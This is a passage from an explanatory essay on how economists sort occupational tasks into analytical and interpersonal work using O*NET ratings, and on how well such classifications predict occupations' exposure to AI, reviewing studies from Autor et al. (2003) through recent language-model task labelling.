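# Social and analytical work in research on AI and jobs: how it is classified and whether it predicts exposure

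## Tasks, occupations and what "exposed to AI" means

Labour economists usually split non-routine thinking work into analytical and interpersonal tasks. Analytical tasks mainly involve working with data, ideas or problems, such as finding a trend in sales figures. Interpersonal tasks mainly involve dealing with other people, such as negotiating a contract or calming an angry customer. Many writers on AI assume that interpersonal tasks are safer from AI. If they are right, the mix of the two in a job should help predict how exposed that job is to AI.

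The assumption is attractive because it is easier to imagine software writing a market report than counseling a couple. Both tasks come from occupations in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what workers in about 900 occupations do and what their jobs require. Business intelligence analysts query databases, write market reports and look for trends that bear on a firm's strategy. Marriage and family therapists counsel couples and ask questions that help clients identify their feelings. On O*NET OnLine, the database's public website, 96% of the therapists surveyed report face-to-face discussions every day, while most of the analysts (63%) report them at least weekly but not daily.

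Customer service representatives do not fit the pattern. They deal with people all day, and every one of those surveyed uses the telephone daily, yet O*NET describes their work as giving "basic or scripted information", and 63% rate repeating the same tasks as extremely important to the job. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that this occupation, with 2.8 million workers, will shrink between 2024 and 2034. It puts both therapists and data scientists, the broader group that includes the analysts, in its fastest-growing category. Such projections deserve only modest weight because, as researchers at the AI developer Anthropic note, past ones added little to a straight-line extrapolation of earlier trends.

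Public opinion also follows the split between social and analytical work only loosely. In Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, 73% of both US adults and AI experts expected AI to reduce the number of cashiers, even though cashiers' work also involves serving people. Fewer than half of each group expected losses among mental health therapists, according to Entrepreneur's *These 3 Professions Are Most Likely to Vanish*, but 26% of the public told Pew they were unsure.

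### Why economists study tasks

Economists ask whether AI can do particular tasks rather than whole jobs, because one job can involve different kinds of work. Besides treating clients, for example, a therapist keeps case files and writes evaluations for divorce courts, and an analyst talks to customers and suppliers besides analyzing data.

*The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets* (Autor, 2013) defines a task as a unit of work activity that produces output, and a skill as a worker's stock of capabilities for performing tasks. Workers apply skills to tasks in exchange for wages. The distinction matters because technology changes which tasks workers with given skills perform. For example, computerized check-in machines took over printing boarding passes and assigning seats from airport gate agents. Computers also helped those agents find alternative flights and issue new tickets faster.

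Job titles can also hide what different workers have in common. Autor gives the example of office clerks and assembly-line operators, who belong to different branches of any official classification although both mostly follow codified procedures. Autor, Levy and Murnane had based their 2003 account of computerisation on this feature, namely whether a worker could do the task by following explicit rules.

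A task that can be automated will not necessarily be automated. With much the same technology available, Nissan used many robots to build cars in Japan and far fewer in India, where wages were about a tenth as high. In Autor's framework, each task goes to the worker or machine that can do it at the lowest cost. Suppose a machine costs *r* an hour and completes *a* units of a task in that time, while a worker earns *w* an hour and completes *b* units. A firm saves money by using the machine only if *r/a* is less than *w/b*. Estimates of what AI can do provide information about *a* but not about *r* or *w*, which is one reason they cannot by themselves forecast employment.

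### How O*NET describes a job

Nearly all the research on AI and occupations in the United States starts from O*NET, a database with several layers. Studies that use different layers can reach different conclusions about the same job.

| Layer | What it records | Example | Usual raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task statements | Activities specific to an occupation | Maintain case files | Workers |
| Work activities | 41 general activities found across occupations | Resolving conflicts and negotiating | Workers |
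| Skills | 35 capacities that people develop | Social perceptiveness | Analysts |
| Abilities | 52 more basic capacities | Inductive reasoning | Analysts |
| Work context | 57 conditions of the job | Frequency of face-to-face discussion | Workers |

The item counts and raters come from O*NET's list of its questionnaires, which also cover knowledge, education and work styles. In some occupations, occupational experts answer in place of workers. According to O*NET OnLine's *O*NET Overview*, the database holds more than 19,000 task statements. Each is linked to one or more of about 2,000 detailed work activities, which are grouped into 325 intermediate activities and then into the 41 general ones. These links let a researcher compare a therapist's tasks with a customer service agent's, even though the two task lists share no wording.

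Researchers commonly measure how interpersonal an occupation is with a composite score. They choose several ratings, such as social perceptiveness and negotiation, and standardise each one by subtracting the average across occupations and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how far occupations typically lie from that average. They then add the results and usually standardise the total too, in which case an occupation that scores +1 is one standard deviation more interpersonal than average.

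The weak point is how researchers choose which O*NET items go into a composite score. O*NET lists conflict with other people as a work activity (resolving conflicts), as a skill (negotiation) and twice under work context (conflict situations, and dealing with unpleasant or angry people), and nothing in the database determines which of these to include. Autor complains that the items are often vague and repetitive, and that with 400 rating scales researchers have to pick and choose. He found O*NET measures useful in his own work but was still "at best only moderately comfortable" with them.

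One of his examples concerns the split between analytical and interpersonal work. O*NET has a skill named "systems evaluation", with sample activities to guide the rater. The low-level sample is working out why a coworker missed a deadline, the middle-level one is understanding why a client is unhappy with a product, and the high-level one is evaluating the performance of a computer system. The scale therefore places analysing a computer above understanding a client, as if it were a harder version of the same task.

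Most items are rated for both importance and level, but the two ratings are so closely correlated across occupations that having both adds less information than it appears to. Workers' own ratings are also hard to interpret. Autor and a colleague asked a sample of Americans how much of their day they spent on short, repetitive tasks, hoping to identify work that computers could do. Food service, cleaning and security workers reported about as much as clerical workers did, even though some of their repetitive tasks, such as mopping floors, were still very hard for a machine.

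O*NET also publishes one set of ratings per occupation, so every therapist counts as the average therapist. This hides differences between workers and can hide change over time. In German surveys of individual workers' activities, most of the shift in tasks between 1979 and 1999 took place within detailed occupations, where fixed occupation scores would have missed it. O*NET does update its ratings, but in batches. The August 2026 release included new data from workers and experts for 208 occupations, according to O*NET's *What's New?* (2026).

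Its methods are changing too. Since December 2025, the ratings of work styles, which include empathy and cooperation, have come from a hybrid method that combines AI with expert judgement. Many exposure scores also come from language models, so a correlation between the two may partly reflect agreement between models. A planned expansion of work context from 57 items to 81 should be more helpful, because it adds items on remote work and digital collaboration, which are relevant to whether dealing with people requires being in the room with them.

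Despite these faults, the ratings are far from random. Occupations that score high on working with data or dealing with people tend to pay more, as one would expect if the scores reflect real differences between occupations.

### Exposure, adoption, automation and job loss

Exposure is the extent to which AI could do or speed up an occupation's tasks. Researchers measure it in different ways. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, follow the most widely used test, under which a task is exposed if AI could cut the time it takes by at least half at equal quality. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) defines a task's exposure as the share of its substantive content that current AI could perform. If AI could take over 40% of the content of writing a court evaluation, and that part takes up 40% of the writing time, the task scores 0.4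 under the second definition but is not exposed under the first, because AI would save less than half the time.

To get from tasks to an occupation, Mouchel and colleagues take an average weighted by working time:

occupation's exposure = sum over tasks of (share of working time × task's exposure score)

If therapists spend 20% of their week on files and reports, which are fully exposed, and 80% with clients, where exposure is zero, the occupation scores 0.2. This does not mean that AI will automate a fifth of therapists or a fifth of the job. The average also doesn't show how exposure is distributed across tasks. A job in which every task scores 0.2 has the same average but no block of work to hand over to AI. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* therefore reports the variance of exposure across a role's tasks alongside the mean. Where exposure is concentrated in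 a few tasks, workers can shift their time to the others, so the therapists could see more clients.

Adoption is the share of workers doing a task who use AI for it. It can be much lower than exposure. Anthropic's 2026 comparison of theoretical capability with use of its chatbot Claude found that language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical work, while observed use reached 33%, according to The Decoder. Mouchel and colleagues list limited access, the cost of fitting AI into existing systems and low demand among the reasons for such gaps. They also warn that low use of Claude in a profession may just mean that people there prefer another product.

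A task is automated when AI does it in place of a worker. A therapist who dictates notes and corrects an AI draft has adopted AI but still does part of the task, which economists call augmentation. Job loss is a further step. *The Capability Ladder* (2026) defines displacement as the net fall in demand for labour after substitution and productivity effects are combined. The combined effect may not be a fall. For example, a firm whose chatbot settles billing questions needs fewer agents to answer them, but it may employ as many agents as before if cheaper service brings in more customers or if it gives its agents new tasks. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) therefore treats exposure, adoption, the reassignment of tasks and employment change as separate stages.

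Researchers have conflated these stages before, with poor results. Anthropic's researchers cite a prominent study that classed about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable to offshoring, but most of those jobs still had healthy employment growth a decade later. The researchers found limited evidence in their own early data that AI has affected employment. The public is more pessimistic. In 2024, 64% of US adults told Pew they expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, and Pew Research Center (2026) found a larger share in June 2026.

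### What it means to predict exposure

A classification can "predict" exposure in several senses, and the same result can look strong in one sense and weak in another. An invented example has ten occupations, five mainly analytical and five mainly interpersonal, each with an exposure score between 0 and 1.

| Group | Exposure scores | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Analytical | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.6 |
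| Interpersonal | 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.4 |

The simplest measure is the difference in group means, which is 0.2 here. The standard deviation of all ten scores is also 0.2, so the gap is one standard deviation, which most social scientists would call large.

A correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. If analytical occupations count as 1 and interpersonal ones as 0, the correlation between label and exposure is 0.5. Its square, R², is 0.25, which means the label accounts for a quarter of the variation in exposure among these occupations. The other three quarters is variation within the two groups. There are 25 possible pairs of one analytical and one interpersonal occupation. The analytical occupation is more exposed in 18 of them, less exposed in four and tied in three. Counting each tie as half gives 19.5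 out of 25, or 0.78. This figure is known as the AUC, and guessing would score 0.5.

A standardised regression coefficient is the number of standard deviations by which exposure changes when a score rises by one standard deviation. With a single predictor, it equals the correlation, which is 0.5 here. Some researchers standardise exposure but leave the label as 0 or 1, which gives a coefficient of 1 for the same ten occupations. Adding predictors also changes what the coefficient means. Managers, for example, do a lot of both analytical and interpersonal work. A regression that includes both scores estimates how exposure varies with analytical work among jobs with equal amounts of interpersonal work. The resulting coefficient can differ from the simple correlation, even in sign.

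Statistical significance helps little in judging any of this. With 900 occupations, a correlation of 0.07 is significant at the 5% level but explains only 0.5% of the variation.

Mouchel and colleagues compared the standard 2023 exposure scores, an example of a good predictor, with observed Claude use across 756 occupations and found a correlation of 0.64 (an R² of about 0.41). This somewhat overstates how well the scores predict use, because Anthropic's measure of use counts a task only if the 2023 scores had already rated it as feasible for AI.

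The unit of comparison and the weighting can also change the results. Averaging tasks into occupations removes much of the variation, so a label may explain a larger share of the differences between occupations than between single tasks. A plain average over occupations gives the 77,800 marriage and family therapists in the United States the same weight as the 2.8 million customer service representatives. If researchers weight by employment instead, customer service representatives dominate the average, and interpersonal work as a whole can look considerably more exposed.

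## How economists separated analytical from interpersonal tasks

Most of the measures economists use to separate analytical from interpersonal tasks come from four studies. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, introduced the split to explain how computers had changed work. Spitz-Oener (2006) applied it to West German workers. Acemoglu and Autor (2011), in *Skills, Tasks and Technologies*, rebuilt it from O*NET ratings. Deming (2017), in *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market*, centred the analysis on social skills. The four studies use different items, so the same job can count as interpersonal in one and not in another.

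| Study | Source of ratings | Analytical items | Interpersonal items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autor and colleagues, 2003 | Government examiners | Level of mathematics required | Responsibility for directing, controlling or planning an activity |
| Spitz-Oener, 2006 | German workers | Researching, analysing, evaluating and planning; making plans, designing, sketching; working out rules; using and interpreting rules | Negotiating, lobbying, coordinating, organising; teaching or training; selling, buying, advising customers, advertising; entertaining or presenting; employing or managing personnel |
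| Acemoglu and Autor, 2011 | O*NET work activities | Analysing data or information; thinking creatively; interpreting the meaning of information for others | Establishing and maintaining relationships; guiding, directing and motivating subordinates; coaching and developing others |
| Deming, 2017 | O*NET, 1998 release | Mathematical reasoning; using mathematics to solve problems; knowledge of mathematics | Coordination; negotiation; persuasion; social perceptiveness |

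### The 2003 measure: mathematics and management

The ratings in the 2003 study came from the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, the predecessor of O*NET. Labor Department examiners observed workplaces and rated more than 12,000 narrowly defined jobs on 44 scales. Autor and colleagues picked one scale for each kind of task. Their analytical measure is the level of mathematics a job requires, from adding two-digit numbers to overseeing the aerodynamic analysis of aircraft and missiles.

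Their "interactive" measure rates how far a job requires someone to accept responsibility for "the direction, control, or planning of an activity". The examiners' handbook gave the examples of designing houses and offices, setting up an accounting system, prosecuting a case in court and commanding the crew of a fishing vessel. The prosecutor and the captain deal with people constantly, but the architect and the accountant could do much of their work alone. The measure therefore mainly captures management and responsibility, and it reflects contact with people only when that contact accompanies them. A care aide who spends the whole day with clients but directs nobody would probably score low.

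Autor and colleagues had a limited choice of scales. They say that the rating is consistently high in occupations with managerial and interpersonal tasks, and they acknowledge that the Dictionary omitted important skills and sampled service jobs thinly. Because the scales had no natural units, they converted each rating into a percentile rank, or "centile", in the distribution of tasks across the 1960 workforce, where the average is 50 by construction.

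A task could involve contact with people and still be routine. The study lists "repetitive customer service", with the bank teller as its example, alongside record-keeping and calculation as work that computers would largely take over. Cash machines had already replaced many of a teller's functions, even though they could not make polite conversation. The study classes persuading, selling and managing others as non-routine, together with medical diagnosis, legal writing and testing hypotheses. The distinction between the customer service representative and the therapist was therefore there from the start, and it depended on whether someone could write down the rules for the work.

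### Why both kinds of work became "abstract"

A theory of computers could group diagnosis with negotiation because programs of the time needed explicit instructions, and nobody could write adequate ones for solving a new problem or forming a persuasive argument. Autor and colleagues cite the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell".

Their model has only two kinds of task:

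output = (routine labour + computer capital)^(1−β) × (non-routine labour)^β

where β, between 0 and 1, is the weight of non-routine tasks in production. Because the formula adds routine labour and computer capital together, one can fully replace the other, and a unit of routine labour cannot earn more than the price of the computing that would replace it. When that price falls, the routine wage falls with it. Firms use more routine input, but they buy it as computers. The extra input makes non-routine labour more productive, as when a better literature search improves a lawyer's research, so some workers move from routine to non-routine tasks. Analytical and interactive tasks both belong to non-routine labour, and none of the predictions depends on the mix between them.

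Analytical and interactive tasks followed similar trends, so the data gave little reason to separate them. Between 1970 and 1998, the average US job moved up 6.8 centiles on the analytical scale and 11.5 on the interactive scale. Both also rose faster in industries that adopted computers faster. For every extra 10 percentage points of growth in computer use per decade, an industry's analytical tasks rose about 1.3 centiles more per decade between 1980 and 1998, and its interactive tasks about 1.6 more.

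When examiners revised the Dictionary between 1977 and 1991, they found slightly more interactive content and slightly less mathematics within the same occupations, which was one sign of divergence between the two kinds of work. But the changes were well under one centile per decade, which is small next to the general rise in both.

Autor and Price (2013) report in *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market* that later researchers tended to merge analytical and interpersonal tasks into one category, "abstract tasks". Their own measure of this category is a simple average of the analytical and interpersonal scales. They extended the series to 2009 and found that both scales had stopped rising at about the same time. The analytical scale was 64.2 in 2000 and 63.9 in 2009, and the interpersonal scale was 66.4 and 66.7.

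Merging analytical and interpersonal tasks into broad abstract, routine and manual categories makes sense for studying what a rule-following machine can do. It is much less helpful for studying whether dealing with people protects a job, because it spreads such work across all three categories. Autor and Price list persuasion as a requirement of abstract tasks but in-person interaction as a requirement of manual tasks, which also include cleaning hotel rooms. Repetitive customer service is classed as routine. If a study finds an effect on "abstract" work, we therefore can't tell whether it comes from mathematicians or negotiators, and the category leaves out most care workers.

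### Getting closer to contact with people

Spitz-Oener's data came from surveys in which German workers reported which activities they performed. A worker's score for a category is the percentage of its listed activities that the worker performs, so someone who does three out of ten interactive activities scores 30.

This list is closer to what most people would call interpersonal work, because it includes teaching, selling and advising customers as well as managing staff. It still omits in-person service, because Spitz-Oener put "serving or accommodating" under non-routine manual tasks. The scores describe individual workers rather than whole occupations, but they don't measure how much time a worker spends on each activity. A worker who advises one customer a month scores the same on that activity as one who advises customers all day.

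Acemoglu and Autor returned to scoring whole occupations, building each score from three O*NET work activities. Two of their three interpersonal items, guiding subordinates and coaching others, are again about management. None of the three is about serving the public, persuading people or settling conflicts, all of which O*NET rates.

Their analytical composite has the opposite problem. One of its three items is "interpreting the meaning of information for others", which O*NET classifies under interacting with others. Including it is defensible, since someone who explains a statistical result has to understand it. But a third of the analytical score then depends on communication, so some of its correlation with an interpersonal score comes from the choice of items rather than from anything about the labour market.

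### Calculating a composite score

The example below calculates a composite score from the 2011 analytical items, where *z* is the standardised rating, (rating − average) ÷ standard deviation. The ratings, averages and standard deviations are all invented, and the ratings use O*NET's importance scale of 1 to 5.

| Item | Average (standard deviation) | Analyst: rating, *z* | Therapist: rating, *z* |
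|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing data or information | 3.2 (0.6) | 4.4, +2.0 | 3.5, +0.5 |
| Thinking creatively | 3.1 (0.6) | 3.4, +0.5 | 3.7, +1.0 |
| Interpreting information for others | 3.0 (0.5) | 3.5, +1.0 | 4.0, +2.0 |
| Sum | | +3.5 | +3.5 |

The last step is to standardise the sums. Their average is already zero, so they only need to be divided by their standard deviation, which depends on how strongly the items are correlated. If every pair of items has a correlation of 0.6, the variance of the sum is 3 + (6 × 0.6) = 6.6, and its standard deviation is about 2.57. The therapist and the analyst then get the same analytical score, 3.5 ÷ 2.57, or 1.36.

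Without the item on interpreting information, the sums are 2.5 for the analyst and 1.5 for the therapist. The standard deviation of a two-item sum is about 1.79, so the scores become 1.40 and 0.84. Including that one disputed item closed a gap of more than half a standard deviation. Real ratings may be less sensitive, but the example shows why the choice of items matters more than the arithmetic.

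Equal weighting is also a choice. Autor and colleagues checked their single-item measures against composites built with principal component analysis, which gives more weight to items that share more variation with the rest. Deming averages his O*NET items and expresses the result as percentile ranks in the 1980 distribution of tasks, on a scale from 0 to 10. He reserves the standardise, average and restandardise method for measuring individual workers' social skills.

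### Why Deming separated them again

Deming wanted to explain why growth in highly skilled jobs was weak after 2000, since it should have continued if computers raised the demand for abstract work. When he split these jobs up, he found that most of the weakness was in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Those occupations' share of US employment rose by 1.33 percentage points in the two decades before 2000, then fell by 0.12 points between 2000 and 2012. The share in other professional, managerial and technical occupations rose by 2.87 points over those 12 years, and the fastest-growing of these, such as management, teaching and nursing, all involved a lot of dealing with people.

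His social skills measure uses four items. O*NET defines coordination as adjusting one's actions in relation to those of others, negotiation as bringing people together to reconcile their differences, persuasion as getting others to change their minds or behaviour, and social perceptiveness as noticing how others react and understanding why. This is the first of the four measures without a separate item for management. His analytical measure covers only mathematics, so a historian or an editor could do a great deal of analysis without scoring high on it.

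In the 2015 draft of the paper, Deming also measured service work separately from social skills, using "assisting and caring for others" and "service orientation". Jobs that score high on service are concentrated in the bottom three tenths of the wage distribution, while jobs that score high on social skills are relatively well paid. Results about "social skills" in this literature therefore apply more readily to lawyers and managers than to care workers.

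Deming expected social skills to resist automation because people read each other using knowledge they can't put into words, which is again Polanyi's point. The draft also noted that programs still couldn't pass for human in five minutes of written conversation, but that evidence is now out of date. The rest of his theory is about how people work together and doesn't depend on what chatbots can do.

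### Social skills as a lower cost of trading tasks

In Deming's model, social skills make it easier for workers to divide up their work. The draft's example has two workers who write research papers. Each paper takes one unit of data analysis and one of writing. In a given time, Jones can complete six units of analysis or three of writing, and Smith can complete three of analysis or six of writing. Working alone, each produces two papers, for a total of four. If Jones does only analysis, Smith does only writing and they trade, they produce six papers.

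When workers swap work, some of it is usually lost to misunderstandings and delays. In the model, the fraction that survives is *S*, a number between 0 and 1 equal to the product of the two workers' social skills. When both specialise, each sends the other 6/(1 + *S*) units and finishes 6*S*/(1 + *S*) papers. That is three papers each when *S* = 1, about 2.7 when *S* = 0.8, and two when *S* = 0.5. Each could finish two papers working alone, so they stop cooperating when *S* falls below 0.5.

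This example predicts that social skills are worth more to people who are good at the rest of their job. If both workers become twice as productive at everything, the gain from perfect cooperation doubles from two papers to four. In economists' terms, social and cognitive skills are complements. The example also predicts that social skills matter most where people's strengths differ from task to task, because Smith and Jones would gain nothing from swapping if they had the same strengths.

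The published version extends this to a continuous range of tasks. The share of tasks that each worker keeps doing personally, because trading them isn't worth the trouble, is

share not traded = −ln(*S*) / θ

where θ is larger when productivity varies more across tasks. If *S* is two thirds, workers don't trade 41% of tasks when θ is 1, but only 20% when θ is 2. Deming interprets a high θ as non-routine work, because the best way of doing it is less settled and there is more to gain from finding the right person for each part. As the model would suggest, O*NET's routine and social skill scores have a correlation of −0.68 across occupations. It is still −0.56 after he controls for ten other task measures.

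Deming's model has no communication tasks. It treats talking as time spent on producing something else, so a team that needs longer meetings for the same output has lower social skills. This describes engineers on a project reasonably well, but it fits therapy poorly because the conversation is the product. Deming suggests treating client work as joint production between worker and customer, which covers some cases. Still, evidence that social skills are valuable within teams is not direct evidence about jobs that consist of dealing with people.

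### What happened to jobs that need both

To see how the two kinds of skill combine, Deming split US occupations into four groups at the median of each score and tracked each group's share of employment from 1980 to 2012. The changes in share are in percentage points and must add up to zero, so the figure for jobs low on both scores follows from the other three.

| | High social skill | Low social skill |
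|---|---|---|
| High mathematics | +7.2 | −3.3 |
| Low mathematics | +4.6 | −8.5 |

Jobs high in mathematics but low in social skills were declining, which the merged "abstract" category had hidden. Wages in those jobs rose by only about 5.9% after inflation over the period, compared with about 26% in jobs high on both scores. This suggests that a shortage of qualified workers did not cause the decline, since a shortage should have raised wages quickly. Deming still finds growth in social-skill jobs after leaving out management, health care and education. Trade and offshoring explain only part of the pattern.

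He then turned to individual workers in a long-running US survey of people who were aged 14 to 22 in 1979. The survey had no proper test of social skills, so he combined how outgoing people said they were and had been at age six with their participation in high school clubs and sports. Workers one standard deviation higher on this measure earned 10.7% more. This premium fell to 5.5% once he accounted for scores on a cognitive test, which had a much larger premium of 20.6%. As the model predicts, the return to social skills was higher, by about two percentage points, for workers one standard deviation above average in cognitive skill.

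A comparison with a younger cohort, at ages 25 to 33, suggests that the labor market had changed. A one-standard-deviation increase in social skills was associated with a 0.7-percentage-point higher chance of full-time work in the older cohort and a 3-point higher chance in the younger one. The wage premium for social skills rose from 2.0% to 3.7%, while that for cognitive skills fell from about 20% to 15%. However, the extra wage gain from having both was close to zero in each cohort, perhaps because this comparison uses a cruder measure of social skills. I would still put more weight on the rising return to social skills than on the claim that the two skills reinforce each other. Kim and Kwon (2024), in *The Growing Importance of Social Skills for Labor Market Outcomes*, found that this return rose largely among college-educated workers.

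### Why it is hard to tell the two scores apart

Jobs that require a lot of analytical work tend to require a lot of interpersonal work too. Deming calls his mathematics and social skill scores "highly correlated". In one of his regressions, workers' skills, education, industry and demographic characteristics explain 31% of the variation in how much social skill their occupations require. Adding four O*NET measures of cognitive work, including the mathematics score, raises this to 67%. The cognitive measures therefore account for just over half of the remaining variation, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.72. The correlation with mathematics alone may be lower, because this figure reflects all four measures.

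Cognitive and social skills overlap much less in people than the two kinds of work do in jobs. Among workers in the 1979 survey, the skills have a correlation of only 0.26, although the crude measure of social skills probably lowers this figure. Employers seem to combine the two kinds of work more than would be expected from how often the skills occur together in people.

The correlation between analytical and interpersonal tasks makes their separate effects harder to estimate. If two predictors have correlation *r*, the standard error of each coefficient is 1/√(1 − *r*²) times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. At *r* = 0.72, it is about 1.44 times as large, which is like losing half the sample. At 0.9, it is 2.3 times as large. Researchers can't compensate by adding more occupations, because O*NET has only about 900.

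The estimates also depend on unusual jobs. Among well-paid occupations, Deming's draft lists actuaries, statisticians, chemical technicians and machinists as high on mathematics and low on social skills. It lists lawyers, dentists, physical therapists, reporters and air traffic controllers as low on mathematics and high on social skills. These groups differ in many other ways, including how much of the work is physical, and the effects of those differences can easily appear in a regression as effects of social skills. "Coordination" can also raise a job's social score when the work involves little personal contact, as with air traffic controllers.

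In the same regression, the coefficient on workers' cognitive scores changes sign once Deming compares occupations with similar cognitive requirements. Workers who score one standard deviation higher are in occupations about 3.5 percentiles higher on social skill before this adjustment and about 0.4 percentiles lower after it. Later studies that regress AI exposure or share prices on both scores have the same ambiguity.

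### Differences between workers in the same occupation

Autor and Michael Handel examined how much tasks differ among workers in the same occupation, using the survey of US workers that included the question about short, repetitive tasks. They measured abstract work by the length of the documents people read, their use of high-school or more advanced mathematics, how often they faced problems that took at least half an hour to solve, and how much of the day they spent supervising others. Tasks varied substantially within occupations. The differences were related to workers' personal characteristics and helped predict who earned more, even among people with the same job title.

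The survey also shows how firmly economists had come to assume that interpersonal work was not routine. Autor and Handel counted having no face-to-face contact with customers, suppliers or students as a sign of routine work. This measure suits a therapist's job, but it makes a customer service job that involves meeting people look less routine, however closely the worker follows a script.

Even a perfect composite measure would be limited as a predictor of exposure, because people in the same occupation do different work. For example, AI could take over far more of the work of a therapist who mostly writes evaluations for divorce courts than of one who sees couples all day.

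## How AI-era studies sort the same tasks

Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026), in *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System*, reviewed 19 core studies of AI's impact on work and found that 16 used O*NET. But researchers in the 2020s sort the database's contents in new ways, and their categories don't match the composite scores from earlier research. Depending on the scheme, answering customers' questions counts as interpersonal work, a "fundamental" skill or a routine task.

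### Categories built around what machines lack

Some researchers classify tasks by starting from what machines do poorly. In *The Future of Employment* (2017), one of the best-known automation forecasts from before ChatGPT, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne named three "engineering bottlenecks", kinds of work they expected to stay hard to automate: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. They measured social intelligence using O*NET ratings of social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others. Deming's social skills measure also includes the first three. The fourth brings in care workers, whom he treated separately.

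Frey and Osborne included social intelligence in their forecast based on an expectation about engineering rather than a finding from job data. As Putka and colleagues point out, they also asked about the automation of whole occupations instead of building up from tasks or skills. Their forecast therefore can't show whether a machine could take over the scripted parts of a salesperson's job and leave the rest. Such expectations also go out of date. In *Rethinking Automation Risk*, Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) looked back at 2019 to 2024 because advances in AI had renewed concerns that earlier forecasts understated the range of exposed occupations.

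Isabella Loaiza and Roberto Rigobon of MIT drew up a newer list of this kind. According to MIT Sloan's *These human capabilities complement AI’s shortcomings*, they argue that AI struggles to draw inferences from small datasets, extrapolate far beyond its training data and act on beliefs that contradict the data. They sort the human capabilities that make up for these limits into five groups, abbreviated as EPOCH: empathy, presence (including personal networks), opinion (covering judgement and ethics), creativity, and hope (covering vision and leadership).

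The empathy and presence groups are the closest to interpersonal work but don't contain all of it. *The EPOCH of AI* (Rigobon, 2026) lists communication and cooperation under empathy, and human interaction, trust and non-verbal cues under presence. It puts leadership and motivation under hope, although both usually involve other people. Critical thinking, causal reasoning and synthesis come under opinion. This means much of what economists call analytical work also counts as a distinctively human capability. A task can therefore get a high EPOCH score for either social or analytical work, which was also the problem with the old "abstract" category.

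O*NET's task statements share little wording across occupations, so Loaiza and Rigobon first grouped them into 750 clusters averaging about 25 statements each. One cluster covers building sales websites in different occupations, and another covers design review in fields from game design to engraving. They scored each cluster separately on its risk of automation, its potential for augmentation and its reliance on EPOCH capabilities, then compared these scores with changes in US employment between 2016 and 2024.

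All five EPOCH groups were associated with employment growth. The association was strongest for hope, followed by opinion, with the two most interpersonal groups behind them. Loaiza mentions the large number of top-level managers in decision-making roles in developed economies. On this evidence, the result reflects management and judgement at least as much as contact with people. It is weak evidence about language models, because most of the study period had passed when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Employment fell where the risk of automation was high, and MIT Sloan attributes this to AI replacing workers, but a correlation over those years can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of other software, trade or the pandemic.

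*Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) applies EPOCH to single tasks. People and a language model both rate their agreement with statements about a task, such as that it requires "recognizing and responding appropriately to the emotions of others". Their ratings can differ widely. On whether lawyers' drafting of legal documents feels pointless, a question about meaning rather than EPOCH, the model's rating was 0.00 ("strongly disagree") and the human rating was 1.93 ("neutral"). This is only one example, but it is a reason to be careful with schemes in which a language model does all the sorting.

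### Skill families that separate talking from social skills

Kochhar's (2023) Pew Research Center report, *Which U.S. Workers Are More Exposed to AI on Their Jobs?*, groups O*NET's 35 skills into five families by what the skills have in common instead of by what machines can't do.

| Family | Skills |
|---|---|
| Social | Instructing, service orientation, monitoring, social perceptiveness, coordination, negotiation, persuasion |
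| Fundamental | Speaking, active listening, writing, reading comprehension, critical thinking, judgment and decision-making, active learning, learning strategies |
| Analytical | Mathematics, science, programming, systems analysis, systems evaluation, complex problem solving, technology design, operations analysis |
| Managerial | Management of personnel, of financial resources and of material resources; time management |
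| Mechanical | Troubleshooting, repairing, installation, quality control analysis and four others concerned with equipment |

The social family contains all four of Deming's items and adds teaching and service. Speaking and active listening are in the fundamental family, presumably because almost every job needs them. This grouping is reasonable, but the work of therapists and customer service representatives consists largely of speaking and listening. For both jobs, the social family captures how well workers read and influence people, while much of the conversation itself is classified as fundamental.

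Pew puts managing people in its managerial family, together with managing money and materials. Autor and colleagues (2003) measured interpersonal work only by responsibility for directing and planning. Their measure therefore has almost nothing in common with Pew's social family, though a casual reader could take both as measures of "social" work.

The analytical family is narrower than its name suggests, since critical thinking and judgement are classed as fundamental skills. The report is inconsistent, however. Kochhar's summary of findings gives critical thinking and writing as examples of analytical skills, while the chapter on skills classes both as fundamental. The classification matters because Pew Research Center found fundamental skills to be most important in even more of the highly exposed jobs than analytical skills. Fundamental skills also include speaking and reasoning, so we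 can't tell which of them explains that result.

Skill ratings are also limited because they measure how important a skill is, not how much time workers spend using it. Social perceptiveness may be very important to a surgeon who spends most of the day operating. To find out how much of a job is interpersonal, a researcher has to sort the job's tasks.

### One label for each task

Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, had a language model put each O*NET task into one of six categories. They adapted their prompt from one that Autor and Thompson wrote in 2025. The original prompt has five categories, and its category for non-routine interpersonal tasks covers counselling, negotiation, selling, managing and caregiving. Autor and Thompson checked 100 of the model's labels by hand and agreed with 89. Under their prompt, both fitting a hat on a customer and managing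 in-house communication courses were labelled interpersonal. Bouquet and Sheffi's main change was to split the interpersonal category in two, with one category for thinking tasks and one for in-person care and service tasks.

For each task, their model (Google's Gemini 3 Flash) receives an identification number, the job title and the task statement. It has no access to O*NET's ratings or any other data. The prompt then defines the categories.

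| Category | Definition, shortened | Examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Routine thinking tasks | Thinking work that a set of ordered instructions can fully specify | Data entry, basic bookkeeping, repetitive customer service |
| Routine manual tasks | Physical work that follows explicit rules | Sorting, repetitive assembly |
| Analytical tasks | Thinking work that needs judgement, problem-solving or creativity and that nobody can fully write down as rules | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, strategic planning |
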